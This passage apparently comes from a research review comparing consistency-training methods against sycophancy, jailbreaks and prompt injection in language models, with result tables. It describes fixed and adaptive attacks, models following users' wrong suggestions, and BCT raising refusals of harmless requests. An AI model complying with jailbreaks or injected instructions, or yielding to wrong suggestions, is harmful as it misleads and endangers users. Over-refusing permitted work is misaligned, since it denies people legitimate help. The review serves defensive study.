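The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) therefore have a loss of zero, although their squared distance is 25. The MLP weights stay frozen, so the model can lower the loss only by changing what the attention blocks pass to the MLPs.

Gautam and colleagues tried four distance measures on Gemma 3 4B, training for one pass through 4,000 sycophancy prompts. The model's BRR before training was 0.532.

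| Distance measure | BRR after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.070 | 87% |
| Smooth L1 (large differences count in proportion, not squared) | 0.094 | 82% |
| Mean squared error | 0.164 | 69% |
| Mean squared error after scaling vectors to length 1 | 0.358 | 33% |

They explain the last result by saying that scaling the vectors destroys useful information about magnitude. But the cosine loss also ignores magnitude and succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, which is twice the cosine loss. Averaging over thousands of entries then makes the loss thousands of times smaller. All four runs used the same learning rate, so the ranking may partly reflect which loss had a suitable scale. A separate learning rate for each measure would make the comparison fairer.

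The size of the reduction also depended on which weights were trained. Two of the four matrices in each attention block determine where its heads attend, and the other two determine what the heads copy and add to the stream. Training one matrix of each kind gave the 87% reduction in the table, and training all four gave 93%.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares where the heads attend. For each shared token, a head's attention weights form a probability distribution over the positions it can read from. AttCT measures how far the wrapped distribution *Q* is from the clean distribution *P*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), and averages over heads as well as layers and tokens:

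> JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*), where *M* = ½ (*P* + *Q*)

The more common KL divergence is infinite if *Q* has zero weight at a position where *P* has some. The JSD avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, which is nonzero wherever either of them is. If a head attends only to "Nitrogen" in the clean run and only to "Oxygen" in the wrapped run, the KL divergence is infinite, while the JSD is 0.69, its maximum. The JSD is also symmetric, so the order of the distributions doesn't matter.

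Gautam and colleagues compared seven candidate losses for attention over 5,000 training steps. Those based on squared error had values in the hundreds, while those based on the JSD stayed near 0.01, but the measures have different units, so a lower value is not in itself an advantage. The least stable candidate compared the attention blocks' output vectors, and its values grew exponentially in later layers. The JSD converged most smoothly, which supports it as a stable choice, but the comparison did not measure how much each candidate reduced sycophancy.

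They also tried mixing in general instruction data, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, to fix incoherent output that later turned out to come from an unrelated bug. With the bug fixed, the largest amount of general data weakened AttCT, whose reduction in BRR fell from 99% to 56%.

AttCT constrains the model less than ACT does. A head can attend to the same tokens as before and still pass on the cue if an earlier layer has copied information about the cue into those tokens. The loss also compares attention only over the text that the two prompts share. If the trainer rescales those weights to sum to one, a head could give 40% of its attention to the user's opinion, divide the rest in the usual proportions, and have a loss of zero. But such a head would still change the vectors, which would tend to disturb the attention patterns of later layers, and the loss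 covers those patterns.

### What each method needs in practice

ACT needs only prompts, while BCT also needs a response to each clean prompt. This adds little work when the response is one letter, but a lot when the model reasons at length. Shah and colleagues let the model write up to 8,192 tokens for each BCT target and ran BCT training on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. The compute ACT needs doesn't depend on response length. ACT's advantage shrinks if the trainer also has to check that the model behaves well on the clean prompts, as Irpan and colleagues did for jailbreaks, because this requires sampling responses anyway.

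ACT has to record or store activations instead. For a model with 30 layers and 4,000 numbers per vector, a shared suffix of 100 tokens gives 12 million target numbers per prompt, and a suffix of six tokens gives 720,000. The trainer also needs code to capture every layer's output, which is why Irpan and colleagues consider BCT easier to use in production.

ACT needed more tuning than BCT in Shah and colleagues' experiments. For ACT, they adjusted the LoRA settings for each model to find the largest change that did not destabilise its text. For BCT, they used the same training setup for all five models, except for the choice of matrices to train. Their jailbreak training sets had about 100 wrapped pairs and 100 harmless prompts. They ran ACT for up to 70 passes through this data, while most of the BCT models they kept had trained for four to six.

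| | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| What the loss compares | The response to the wrapped prompt with the recorded response to the clean prompt | Residual-stream vectors on the wrapped prompt with those on the clean prompt |
| Where it applies | Response tokens, at the model's output | Prompt tokens in the shared suffix, at every layer |
| Prompt pairs | Any two prompts that should get the same response | Two prompts with the same ending, after the cue |
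| Responses to sample for training | One per clean prompt, including any reasoning | None |
| Activations to record | None | Clean vectors, stored once or recomputed at each step, and wrapped vectors at each step |
| Access to the model | A fine-tuning service is enough | Weights and internal activations |
| Data that protects ordinary behaviour (optional) | General requests with responses | Harmless prompts paired with themselves |

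## Effects on sycophancy

Three groups have each trained the same models with both BCT and ACT to compare how well the methods reduce the effect of a user's wrong suggestion, and their results conflict. Irpan and colleagues found the two methods about equally good. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT removed nearly all of the suggestion's effect and BCT almost none. Gupta and colleagues found BCT better on one model and ACT better on the other. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in how the groups carried out BCT training.

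### Suggestions like those in training

Irpan and colleagues trained five Google models on science and reasoning questions and tested them on MMLU questions that came with a wrong suggestion. For each method, they tried several learning rates and kept the run with the highest harmonic mean of resistance to the suggestions and accuracy on questions without them. This mean is low if either number is low, so a model that resisted every suggestion but answered the questions badly would still score poorly.

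The table shows the percentage of answers that avoided the suggested option. The last column is for models fine-tuned on answers from the older GPT-3.5 instead of their own.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT | DPO | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
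| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

ACT and BCT are within 2.4 points of each other on all four Gemma models. The error margins of about one point either way reflect only the choice of test questions. Irpan and colleagues report one run per method, and repeat runs can differ by as much as ACT and BCT do. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with BCT three times on their own data, the rate at which it followed wrong suggestions had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the error margins, while BCT's gain of 3.2 points is not.

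DPO was the best method on the smallest model and the worst on Gemini. On the other three models, it gained only 1.5 to 4.7 points, much less than either consistency method. Training on GPT-3.5's answers worked as well as training on the model's own answers for Gemma 2 2B, but it had no effect on Gemma 2 27B and made Gemini more sycophantic. So for the stronger models, it matters that the training targets are their own answers.

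These percentages understate what the methods achieved, because even a model that ignored the suggestion would sometimes pick the suggested option by mistake. Gemma 2 27B answers 77% of the clean questions correctly, so it could score at most about 92% if its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. ACT closed 55% of the gap between 70.4% and that maximum, and BCT closed 44%. By the same estimate, ACT removed 40% to 55% of the suggestion's effect across the four Gemma models, and BCT removed 34% to 45%. On Gemini, ACT removed about 6% and BCT about 30%.

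Gautam and colleagues got very different figures. They used rank-8 LoRA to train five open models, including two from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, for one pass through 4,000 prompts. The table gives the BRR on MMLU questions.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.520 | 0.524 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.451 | 0.413 | −0.008 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
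| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.378 | 0.242 | −0.002 | 0.086 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.198 | 0.245 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

Averaged over the five models, ACT reduced the BRR to 3% of its starting value, AttCT to about 9%, MLPCT to about 10%, and BCT to 95%. BCT's results varied by model. It reduced the BRR by over a third on Qwen3 4B but slightly increased it on Qwen3 8B. Gautam and colleagues also combined pairs of activation-level methods on three of the models, either alternating between the two methods or running one after the other. The combinations did no better overall than the stronger method alone.

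The choice of models can't explain the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results, because both studies tested Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT removed about 45% of the suggestion's effect on these models, while Gautam and colleagues found that it removed none on the 4B model and 8% on the 27B model. The ACT results for these models also conflict, since ACT removed a little under half of the effect in one study and practically all of it in the other.

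Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 questions. They trained each model three times per method, chose learning rates with Irpan and colleagues' criterion and tested on new questions. Before training, Gemma followed a wrong suggestion on 49.0% of the questions that it could otherwise answer, and Llama did so on 55.5%. RMCT reduced these rates the most, to 9.1% on Gemma and 4.2% on Llama. On Gemma, BCT came next at 11.6%, followed by ACT at 24.1% and AttCT at 25.7%. On Llama, ACT came next at 23.6%, followed by AttCT at 27.4% and BCT at 35.0%, although the gap between AttCT and BCT could be due to chance.

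Further training partly reversed the improvements. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every model for another 125 steps on ordinary instructions, as a developer might when adding a feature. The Llama model trained with BCT then followed wrong suggestions 49.2% of the time, up from 35.0%, and the one trained with ACT did so 43.4% of the time, up from 23.6%. The same fine-tuning also raised the original Llama's rate from 55.5% to 69.9%, so most of the increase seems to be a general effect of the instructions. Both trained models still followed wrong suggestions less often than the original.

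### Untrained kinds of cue

A developer can't anticipate every cue, so it matters whether training on one kind also reduces the effect of others. The held-out test reported by Gautam and colleagues doesn't measure this. Gupta and colleagues examined the evaluation code and found that only the questions were new, while the cues used the same templates as the training data. Gautam and colleagues report that BRR on this test fell to 4% of its starting value with ACT, 2% with AttCT and 78% with BCT. On Llama, ACT left a BRR of 0.002. When Gupta and colleagues trained Llama with ACT on their own data, which does not contain those templates verbatim, the BRR was 0.057.

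Their own test of transfer used five kinds of cue that never appeared in training. The table gives harmful-cue following in per cent.

| Cue | Gemma, before | BCT | ACT | Llama, before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 49.0 | 11.6 | 24.1 | 55.5 | 35.0 | 23.6 |
| Model's own earlier answer, planted in the chat | 79.4 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 75.1 | 58.0 | 61.8 |
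| Irrelevant fact about an option | 25.5 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 50.4 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 42.6 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 73.7 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 50.9 | 74.3 | 41.6 |
| Black square next to an option | 44.0 | 29.2 | 43.8 | 28.4 | 36.8 | 19.5 |
| Average of the five untrained cues | 54.6 | 42.1 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 32.6 |

On average, BCT removed 23% of the effect of untrained cues on Gemma and none on Llama, while ACT removed 12% on Gemma and 23% on Llama. Both methods transferred well to the irrelevant fact, which was the weakest cue to begin with, and neither clearly helped against the wrongly labelled example.

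BCT's average effect on Llama was zero because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The model became more resistant to an answer planted as its own, but it accepted an argument for a wrong option on 74.3% of questions, up from 50.9%. Gemma also accepted such arguments more often. In Chua and colleagues' original experiment on GPT-3.5, BCT had slightly reduced the effect of such arguments. The training data may explain the difference. Half of Chua and colleagues' training pairs contained written reasoning, so GPT-3.5 practiced producing its own argument when a cue pointed to another answer. Gupta and colleagues trained on single letters, which may teach a model to discount "I think it's (A)" without teaching it anything about bad arguments. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

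RMCT transferred best, with averages of 28.2% on Gemma and 18.8% on Llama. Gemma's figure needs a correction because the model prefers to answer (D) and so ignores many cues for other letters. Gupta and colleagues therefore shifted the original model's answers to match the trained model's letter frequencies and measured the remaining improvement. By this measure, RMCT improved results on untrained cues by 19 points on both models. BCT improved them by 16 points on Gemma but almost nothing on Llama, where ACT improved them by 7.

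### Why the results conflict

A low learning rate probably explains most of BCT's failure in Gautam and colleagues' experiments. Their paper doesn't give the BCT learning rate for the sycophancy runs, but Gupta and colleagues examined the configuration files in the published code, which set it to 0.000001 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.000005 for Llama. After searching over a range of rates, Gupta and colleagues chose 0.0001 for Gemma 2 2B, which is 100 times higher than the Gemma 3 4B rate, and 0.00005 for Llama, which is 10 times higher.

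They also ran BCT on Gemma 2 2B at several rates and scored the results with Gautam and colleagues' own MMLU test:

| BCT learning rate | BRR |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.540 |
| 0.00001 | 0.543 |
| 0.00003 | 0.352 |
| 0.0001 | 0.145 |
| 0.0003 | 0.261 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate in the Gemma 3 4B file, BCT removed none of the effect. At 0.0001 it removed 73%. Only the learning rate differs between these runs, so they are strong evidence that a low rate weakens BCT, although they used Gemma 2 2B, which was not one of Gautam and colleagues' five models. A low rate weakens ACT much less, because ACT hardly depends on the rate. On validation questions, ACT's harmonic mean of resistance and accuracy for Gemma stayed between 0.53 and 0.56 as the rate increased a hundredfold, while BCT's varied between 0.45 and 0.57.

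Part of the reason may be the number of updates. Gupta and colleagues updated the weights after every example for ACT and after every 16 for BCT. The added instructions doubled the size of BCT's data, but one pass still involved only about 150 updates, compared with about 1,200 for ACT. Optimisers of the Adam family, the usual choice for this work, move each weight by very roughly the learning rate at each update, so BCT would need a rate about eight times higher to move the weights as far. The search selected a rate ten times higher for BCT than for ACT on both models, which is close to this rough estimate.

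Gautam and colleagues' numbers are not a mistake in the ordinary sense. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the original recipe on Llama, they got a BRR of 0.180 for BCT and 0.019 for ACT, almost the same as the published 0.189 and 0.019. The figure of 95% is a fair description of BCT with those settings, but it says little about what BCT can do. Another result from Gautam and colleagues points the same way. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT trained only on jailbreaks reduced the held-out sycophancy ratio to 0.42, while BCT trained on sycophancy itself reached only 0.66. It would be strange for jailbreak data to teach resistance to suggestions better than examples of suggestions do, unless the sycophancy run was too weak. (The two ratios come from separate tables whose figures for MLPCT don't agree, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

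LoRA size is a poor explanation, because Gupta and colleagues also used rank 8 and BCT worked once they raised the learning rate. Their BCT runs adapted all four matrices in each attention block, while ACT adapted two, so BCT had more trainable weights. Gautam and colleagues varied the rank only for AttCT on Gemma 3 4B, where ranks 8 and 32 reduced the BRR by 99% and 98%. Irpan and colleagues trained the attention weights in full, which may have helped BCT in their experiments.

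The choice of tokens in the loss matters more. Gautam and colleagues' code, which Gupta and colleagues ran unmodified, includes the prompt in BCT's loss, whereas Irpan and colleagues left it out. Gupta and colleagues also trained Gemma with a version of BCT that computed the loss only on the response and used no instruction data. The rate at which Gemma followed harmful cues fell to 4.5% for the trained cue and an average of 19.3% for the untrained ones. On Gautam and colleagues' MMLU test, this version had a BRR of 0.011, lower than ACT's 0.081.

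The response-only version's higher learning rate can't account for the whole improvement, because that version also had the better validation score at all four learning rates included in both searches. Each score comes from a single training run and combines resistance with accuracy. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the instruction data.

Gupta and colleagues trained a control model on the same data as BCT but without the cues, which gives some evidence about the effect of the instruction data, written by other models. On Llama, the control followed the user's suggestion on 59.2% of questions, compared with 55.5% for the original model, and its average for untrained cues rose from 42.1% to 54.5%. BCT therefore looks better on Llama against the control than against the original model. It was 24 points below the control for the trained cue and 12 points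 below it for the others. On Gemma, BCT was only 12 points below the control for the trained cue. The consistency part of BCT thus reduced sycophancy more on Llama than on Gemma, but the rest of the training cancelled much of the gain.

Training on general instructions doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on general instructions alone, and its resistance to suggestions rose from 65% to 74%. Part of that gain came from the model giving a readable letter more often, as the number of unreadable answers fell from 26 out of 200 to 3.

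Comparisons that score answers by the first token can treat ACT and BCT unequally. Llama often writes "(B)", and its tokeniser treats the bracket and the letter as one token. Gupta and colleagues at first scored the most probable plain letter, which disagreed with the answer Llama wrote on 7% of prompts for the original model, 12% after ACT and 20% after BCT. This error made BCT appear to increase how often the model followed untrained cues, until they scored the written answers instead. There is no sign that this happened in the other two studies, but it could easily hide or create a difference of a few points.

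BCT can work with direct letter answers, since Chua and colleagues' version with almost no written reasoning still transferred to biases it wasn't trained on. The letter format probably hurts BCT when combined with a loss that includes the prompt.

The position of the cue partly explains the remaining differences. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question, but their test kept the varied positions of the original data. On test questions with the cue in front, BCT removed 82% of the effect on Gemma and 96% on Llama, while ACT removed 80% and 83%. BCT's overall deficit on Llama and ACT's on Gemma therefore come from cues in other positions. These percentages are based on only 33 questions for Gemma and 42 for Llama. They are consistent with the result on Gautam and colleagues' MMLU test, where the same recipes gave Gemma a lower BRR with ACT (0.081) than with BCT (0.145).

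The suggestion's position in the prompt might also explain why ACT removed only about half of the effect in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. They took their data and set-up from Chua and colleagues, who varied where the suggestion appeared, and ACT can do little about a suggestion near the end of the prompt. Irpan and colleagues do not break their results down by position, so this is a guess.

Overall, the evidence favours Irpan and colleagues' finding that ACT and BCT are about equally good against a familiar suggestion, provided that the trainer tunes BCT and applies its loss to the response. The learning rate is easier to choose for ACT, which works across a wide range of them.

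### From multiple choice to conversation

Nearly all of these results are based on which answer letter the model chooses. ACT should do well on such tests because it constrains the first token of a response most directly, and the first token or two usually contain the whole answer.

In the three comparisons, the closest to a conversational test is a set of opinion questions that Anthropic generated with language models. They cover politics, philosophy and natural language processing research, and the score is the share of answers that match the user's views. A score of 0.50 means no sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues' five models averaged 0.90 before training and about 0.80 after either BCT or ACT. They list this test among the problems none of the methods solved.

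BCT's average depends heavily on Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 0.917 to 0.462. The other four models averaged 0.875 after BCT and 0.794 after ACT. Gemma 3 27B still had a BRR of 0.413 on MMLU, so it had hardly stopped following suggestions, although its score of 0.462 alone would suggest that BCT had eliminated its sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar drop on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.848 to 0.466 after BCT, while ACT left the score at 0.838. In their runs at other learning rates, the BCT score was 0.656, 0.807 and 0.730, with no clear trend. A model that chose letters without regard to the question would also score about 0.50 if the options were balanced. Neither group checked for this on the opinion questions, so the low scores are weak evidence that BCT made these models more independent of the user.

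BCT has one encouraging result in conversations with several turns. In Chua and colleagues' "Are you sure?" test, it made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers about two thirds less often. Nobody has published the same test for ACT.

Gautam and colleagues compared the methods over long conversations, but they measured distress instead of agreement. A simulated user rejected every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, and the researchers trained the model to keep its replies as calm as they were at the start. On ordinary chat requests, the share of highly distressed replies at the last turn fell from 62% to zero with BCT and rose to 90% with ACT. They argue that matching activations suits this problem badly because most of a long conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt. The same difficulty would arise when a user repeatedly pressures a model to agree over many messages.

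Much everyday sycophancy, such as overpraising a user's business plan or poem, has no wrong option to count, and none of the three comparisons tested it. They also provide little evidence about models that reason before they answer, because Irpan and colleagues switched off Gemini's thinking mode and Gupta and colleagues asked for single-letter answers.

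## Effects on compliance with jailbreaks

ACT and BCT differ more in their effects on jailbreaks than on sycophancy, but the two main comparisons had opposite results on which works better against jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT blocked far more attacks. Shah and colleagues found that ACT resisted attacks better, especially those from attackers trained to defeat one particular model. Shah and colleagues used models that reason before they answer and changed how both methods work.

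### Fixed attacks on models that answer directly

Irpan and colleagues built their training pairs from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain request but complied with the same request wrapped in jailbreak text. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on how often the model initially refused. They tested on ClearHarm (1,068 prompts after they added jailbreak text) and WildguardTest (2,040 prompts), using a mix of familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

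| Model | ClearHarm, before | ACT | BCT | WildguardTest, before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 39.2 | 21.9 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 44.4 | 24.6 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 55.5 | 38.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 47.2 | 24.0 | 8.4 |

BCT led to a lower rate of compliance with jailbreaks than ACT in all ten comparisons. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the ClearHarm rate by 96%, while ACT cut it by 23%. ACT had a larger effect on the older Gemma 2 models, where it cut the rate by 69% and 81%.

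Part of BCT's lead over ACT reflects a tradeoff, because BCT's models also refused more harmless requests. A different learning rate would probably not have closed the gap, since ACT had trouble reducing successful attacks on Gemini in all of Irpan and colleagues' runs. Errors by the judge are also too rare to explain the gap. Irpan and colleagues labelled 80 responses themselves, choosing likely borderline cases, and agreed with the judge on 91%.

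Training on the model's own answers mattered less for jailbreaks than for sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues also trained three models on responses from the previous model generation. On ClearHarm, this led to lower compliance than BCT for Gemma 3 4B (3.9% against 33.7%) and Gemma 3 27B (6.1% against 11.0%), but higher compliance for Gemini (11.2% against 2.9%). An older model may provide good refusals to train on even if it answers exam questions poorly.

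When refusing jailbreaks, Gemini tended to decline outright after BCT. After ACT, it gave more explanation for its refusals and more often played along with a role-play while withholding the harmful information. Irpan and colleagues suggest that BCT makes responses less varied because it trains the model on specific words.

### Possible reasons for ACT's weakness

Irpan and colleagues point out that ACT's loss covers only the shared suffix, which makes it less effective when a jailbreak adds text after the request. ACT still made those attacks less successful. Shah and colleagues later got a strong defence from a suffix of about six tokens, so a short suffix does not rule out a strong defence.

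Irpan and colleagues also speculate that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe prompts with high precision and low recall. Such a model would seldom mistake a harmless request for a harmful one but would miss many harmful ones. This hypothesis fits the results but doesn't explain why ACT would produce such a detector.

Averaging the loss over the whole suffix may have been part of the problem. When the jailbreak text comes before the request, the suffix includes the request. If the request has 40 tokens and the chat format adds six, those last six make up only 13% of the positions averaged, although they probably have the most influence on whether the model starts with a refusal. Nobody has tested this explanation.

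Long answers are a further difficulty for ACT because the model can still attend to the added text while it writes. It can begin its reply to a jailbreak cautiously and comply later, whereas a multiple-choice answer ends almost immediately.

Since ACT applies to the prompt and BCT to the response, Irpan and colleagues tried training Gemini with both at once. The combined model's average attack success rate over the two tests was 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone and 38.1% for ACT alone. They suspect that BCT's gradients dominated ACT's, whose loss had a very small weight.

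### Reasoning models and adaptive attackers

Shah and colleagues trained five open reasoning models on about 100 jailbreak pairs each, using the same pairs for ACT and BCT. Their fixed test used one prepared attack for each of 98 new requests.

The adaptive test used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding the attacker when the defended model gave harmful answers. Each attacker trained on 15 requests and then made 40 attempts at each of 85 others. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. The adaptive figures for ACT and BCT cover the 85 new requests, while those for the undefended models cover all 100.

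| Model | Fixed attacks, before | ACT | BCT | Adaptive attacks, before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 30 | 58 |

Both methods reduced the success of fixed attacks on every model, although BCT had little effect on Qwen3 1.7B. Against the adaptive attackers, ACT did better on four models and tied with BCT on GPT OSS. On Phi-4-reasoning, ACT's advantage was larger for the requests the attacker had practised on. The attacker succeeded on 67% of these after BCT and none after ACT, but these figures are rough because there were only 15 requests.

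A low success rate in the adaptive test shows only that this attacker failed. After BCT, Qwen3 1.7B complied with 51% of the fixed attacks, each tried once, but the trained adaptive attacker got it to comply with only 31% of requests, with 40 attempts at each. The attacker had evidently not found the best available attacks. Shah and colleagues also caution that neither defence is complete and that an attacker with access to the model's gradients might get past both.

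### What changed between the studies

Shah and colleagues applied ACT's loss only to the chat-format tokens, so the training acted only on the model's state just before it started to reason. Irpan and colleagues applied the loss to a suffix that could also include much of the request.

BCT had a harder task in Shah and colleagues' experiments, where the training targets included long reasoning, than in Irpan and colleagues', where Gemini's thinking mode was off and BCT only had to teach a refusal. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that BCT ties the refusal to a particular line of reasoning, so the model complies if an attack makes it reason differently. A test in which they replaced the model's reasoning supports this.

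They also added a loss on harmless prompts to both methods. This loss protects ordinary behaviour, so a trainer can apply ACT more strongly without making the model refuse everything. It may also have made BCT less effective, if some of BCT's strength in the earlier study came from refusing too readily.

The amount of training data may also have favoured ACT in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Irpan and colleagues had at least eight times as many jailbreak pairs, and BCT needed far more than 100 pairs in Imran and colleagues' experiments. Shah and colleagues also tuned ACT more closely than BCT. Neither they nor Irpan and colleagues varied these factors one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

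### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT's weakness against adaptive attackers could come from its fixed targets rather than from training the output. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tested a version without fixed targets. The model being trained writes a response *y* to the wrapped prompt *w*. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the same response as if it had followed the clean prompt *c*. For each token, the loss uses the difference:

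> δ(*t*) = log π(*y*(*t*) | *w*, *y*(1), …, *y*(*t*−1)) − log π₀(*y*(*t*) | *c*, *y*(1), …, *y*(*t*−1))

Suppose the model begins to comply with a jailbreak by writing a token it gives a probability of 0.60. Given the same harmful request without the jailbreak, the original model would give that token a probability of 0.01. The log probabilities differ by ln 60, or about 4.1, so training makes the token less likely. Averaged over the model's own responses, this difference is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Training therefore corrects the model's own mistakes, including those partway through a response, whereas BCT only trains it on text that is already good.

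Han and colleagues compared this on-policy method with BCT on Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and GPT OSS 20B. Fixed attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training, at most 1% after on-policy training and at most 4% after BCT. An adaptive attacker like the one in Shah and colleagues' study succeeded on about 97% of requests before training. Its success rate fell to 12% on Qwen3 4B and 4% on Qwen3 8B after BCT, and to 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The two methods did about equally well on GPT OSS, but BCT made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

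The paper gives conflicting figures for how well BCT defends against jailbreaks. The abstract reports an average defence rate of 87%, the introduction states that the attacker succeeds on 87% of requests, and the results section reports that the attacker succeeds on 5% on average. The 5% figure is probably correct because it fits the individual results.

On-policy training, like BCT, supervises only the output, so its near-perfect defence suggests that a method can withstand this kind of attacker without matching activations. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses. On the Qwen models, on-policy training sampled eight responses per prompt in each of 12 to 18 passes through the data, while BCT reused one stored response for five or six passes. Han and colleagues did not test ACT alongside on-policy training.

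Their results for BCT on Qwen3 8B also differ sharply from Shah and colleagues'. Adaptive attackers succeeded on 4% of requests in their study and 31% in Shah and colleagues', although both groups trained on about 100 harmful pairs. BCT's robustness therefore depends heavily on how it is trained, and the advantage Shah and colleagues found for ACT may partly reflect a weak version of BCT.

### Prompt injection

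A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in material that the user asks the model to process, such as a web page or an email. The model should carry out the user's task and ignore the hidden instruction. Shah and colleagues trained the same five models on 500 ordinary requests and 500 prompt pairs, in which the clean prompt contained the material without the injection.

The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on AlpacaFarm, one of the benchmarks. An attack succeeded if the model's response began with a particular word. The adaptive attacker had eight attempts at each example, and the example counted as a success if any attempt worked.

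| Model | Fixed attacks, before | ACT | BCT | Adaptive attacks, before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 100 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.8 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 96.3 | 59.3 | 94.4 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 80.3 | 39.3 | 27.6 | 100 | 37.0 | 57.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 90.9 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 100 | 96.3 | 98.1 |

Gemma 4 shows how misleading fixed attacks can be. Both methods brought their success rate close to zero, yet the adaptive attacker broke nearly every example. (Another table in the paper gives 100% for both methods on Gemma 4 and 41.7% for BCT on Phi-4-reasoning.)

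ACT clearly outperformed BCT on the two Qwen models and GPT OSS. BCT did slightly better on Phi-4-reasoning but severely degraded that model's performance on ordinary tasks. Even ACT's best result left more than a third of the examples vulnerable, so neither method solves prompt injection.

A model can also resist an injection by producing nothing useful, so Shah and colleagues counted the examples in which the model, on at least one of the eight attempts, completed the user's task without obeying the injection. On GPT OSS, the share was 39.8% after ACT and 68.5% after BCT, so ACT's greater resistance on that model came with less useful behaviour. On the other four models, the share was higher after ACT, though only slightly on Gemma 4.

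Both methods did better against fixed attacks than two existing defences that Shah and colleagues tried on Qwen3 8B. On AlpacaFarm, attacks succeeded 56.5% of the time against SecAlign, which applies DPO to responses with and without the injection. They succeeded 50.2% of the time against PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injections, even on the generous assumption that it blocked every attack it detected. The comparison puts SecAlign at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for models that don't reason before answering.

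### A third comparison

Gautam and colleagues found that BCT barely changed jailbreak rates. Using the same filter as Irpan and colleagues, they started from 400 requests per model and kept between 65 and 175. They trained for 500 steps and tested on 100 prompts from each of three collections. The ClearHarm results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Before | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
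| Gemma 3 4B | 51 | 61 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49 | 51 | 50 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 27 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 34 | 36 | 30 |

With 100 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so most of the changes after BCT and MLPCT could be due to chance. Irpan and colleagues' success with BCT on both Gemma 3 models suggests that the recipe caused the poor result here. The low learning rate that weakened BCT in Gautam and colleagues' sycophancy runs might also have weakened it here, although Gupta and colleagues checked only the sycophancy runs.

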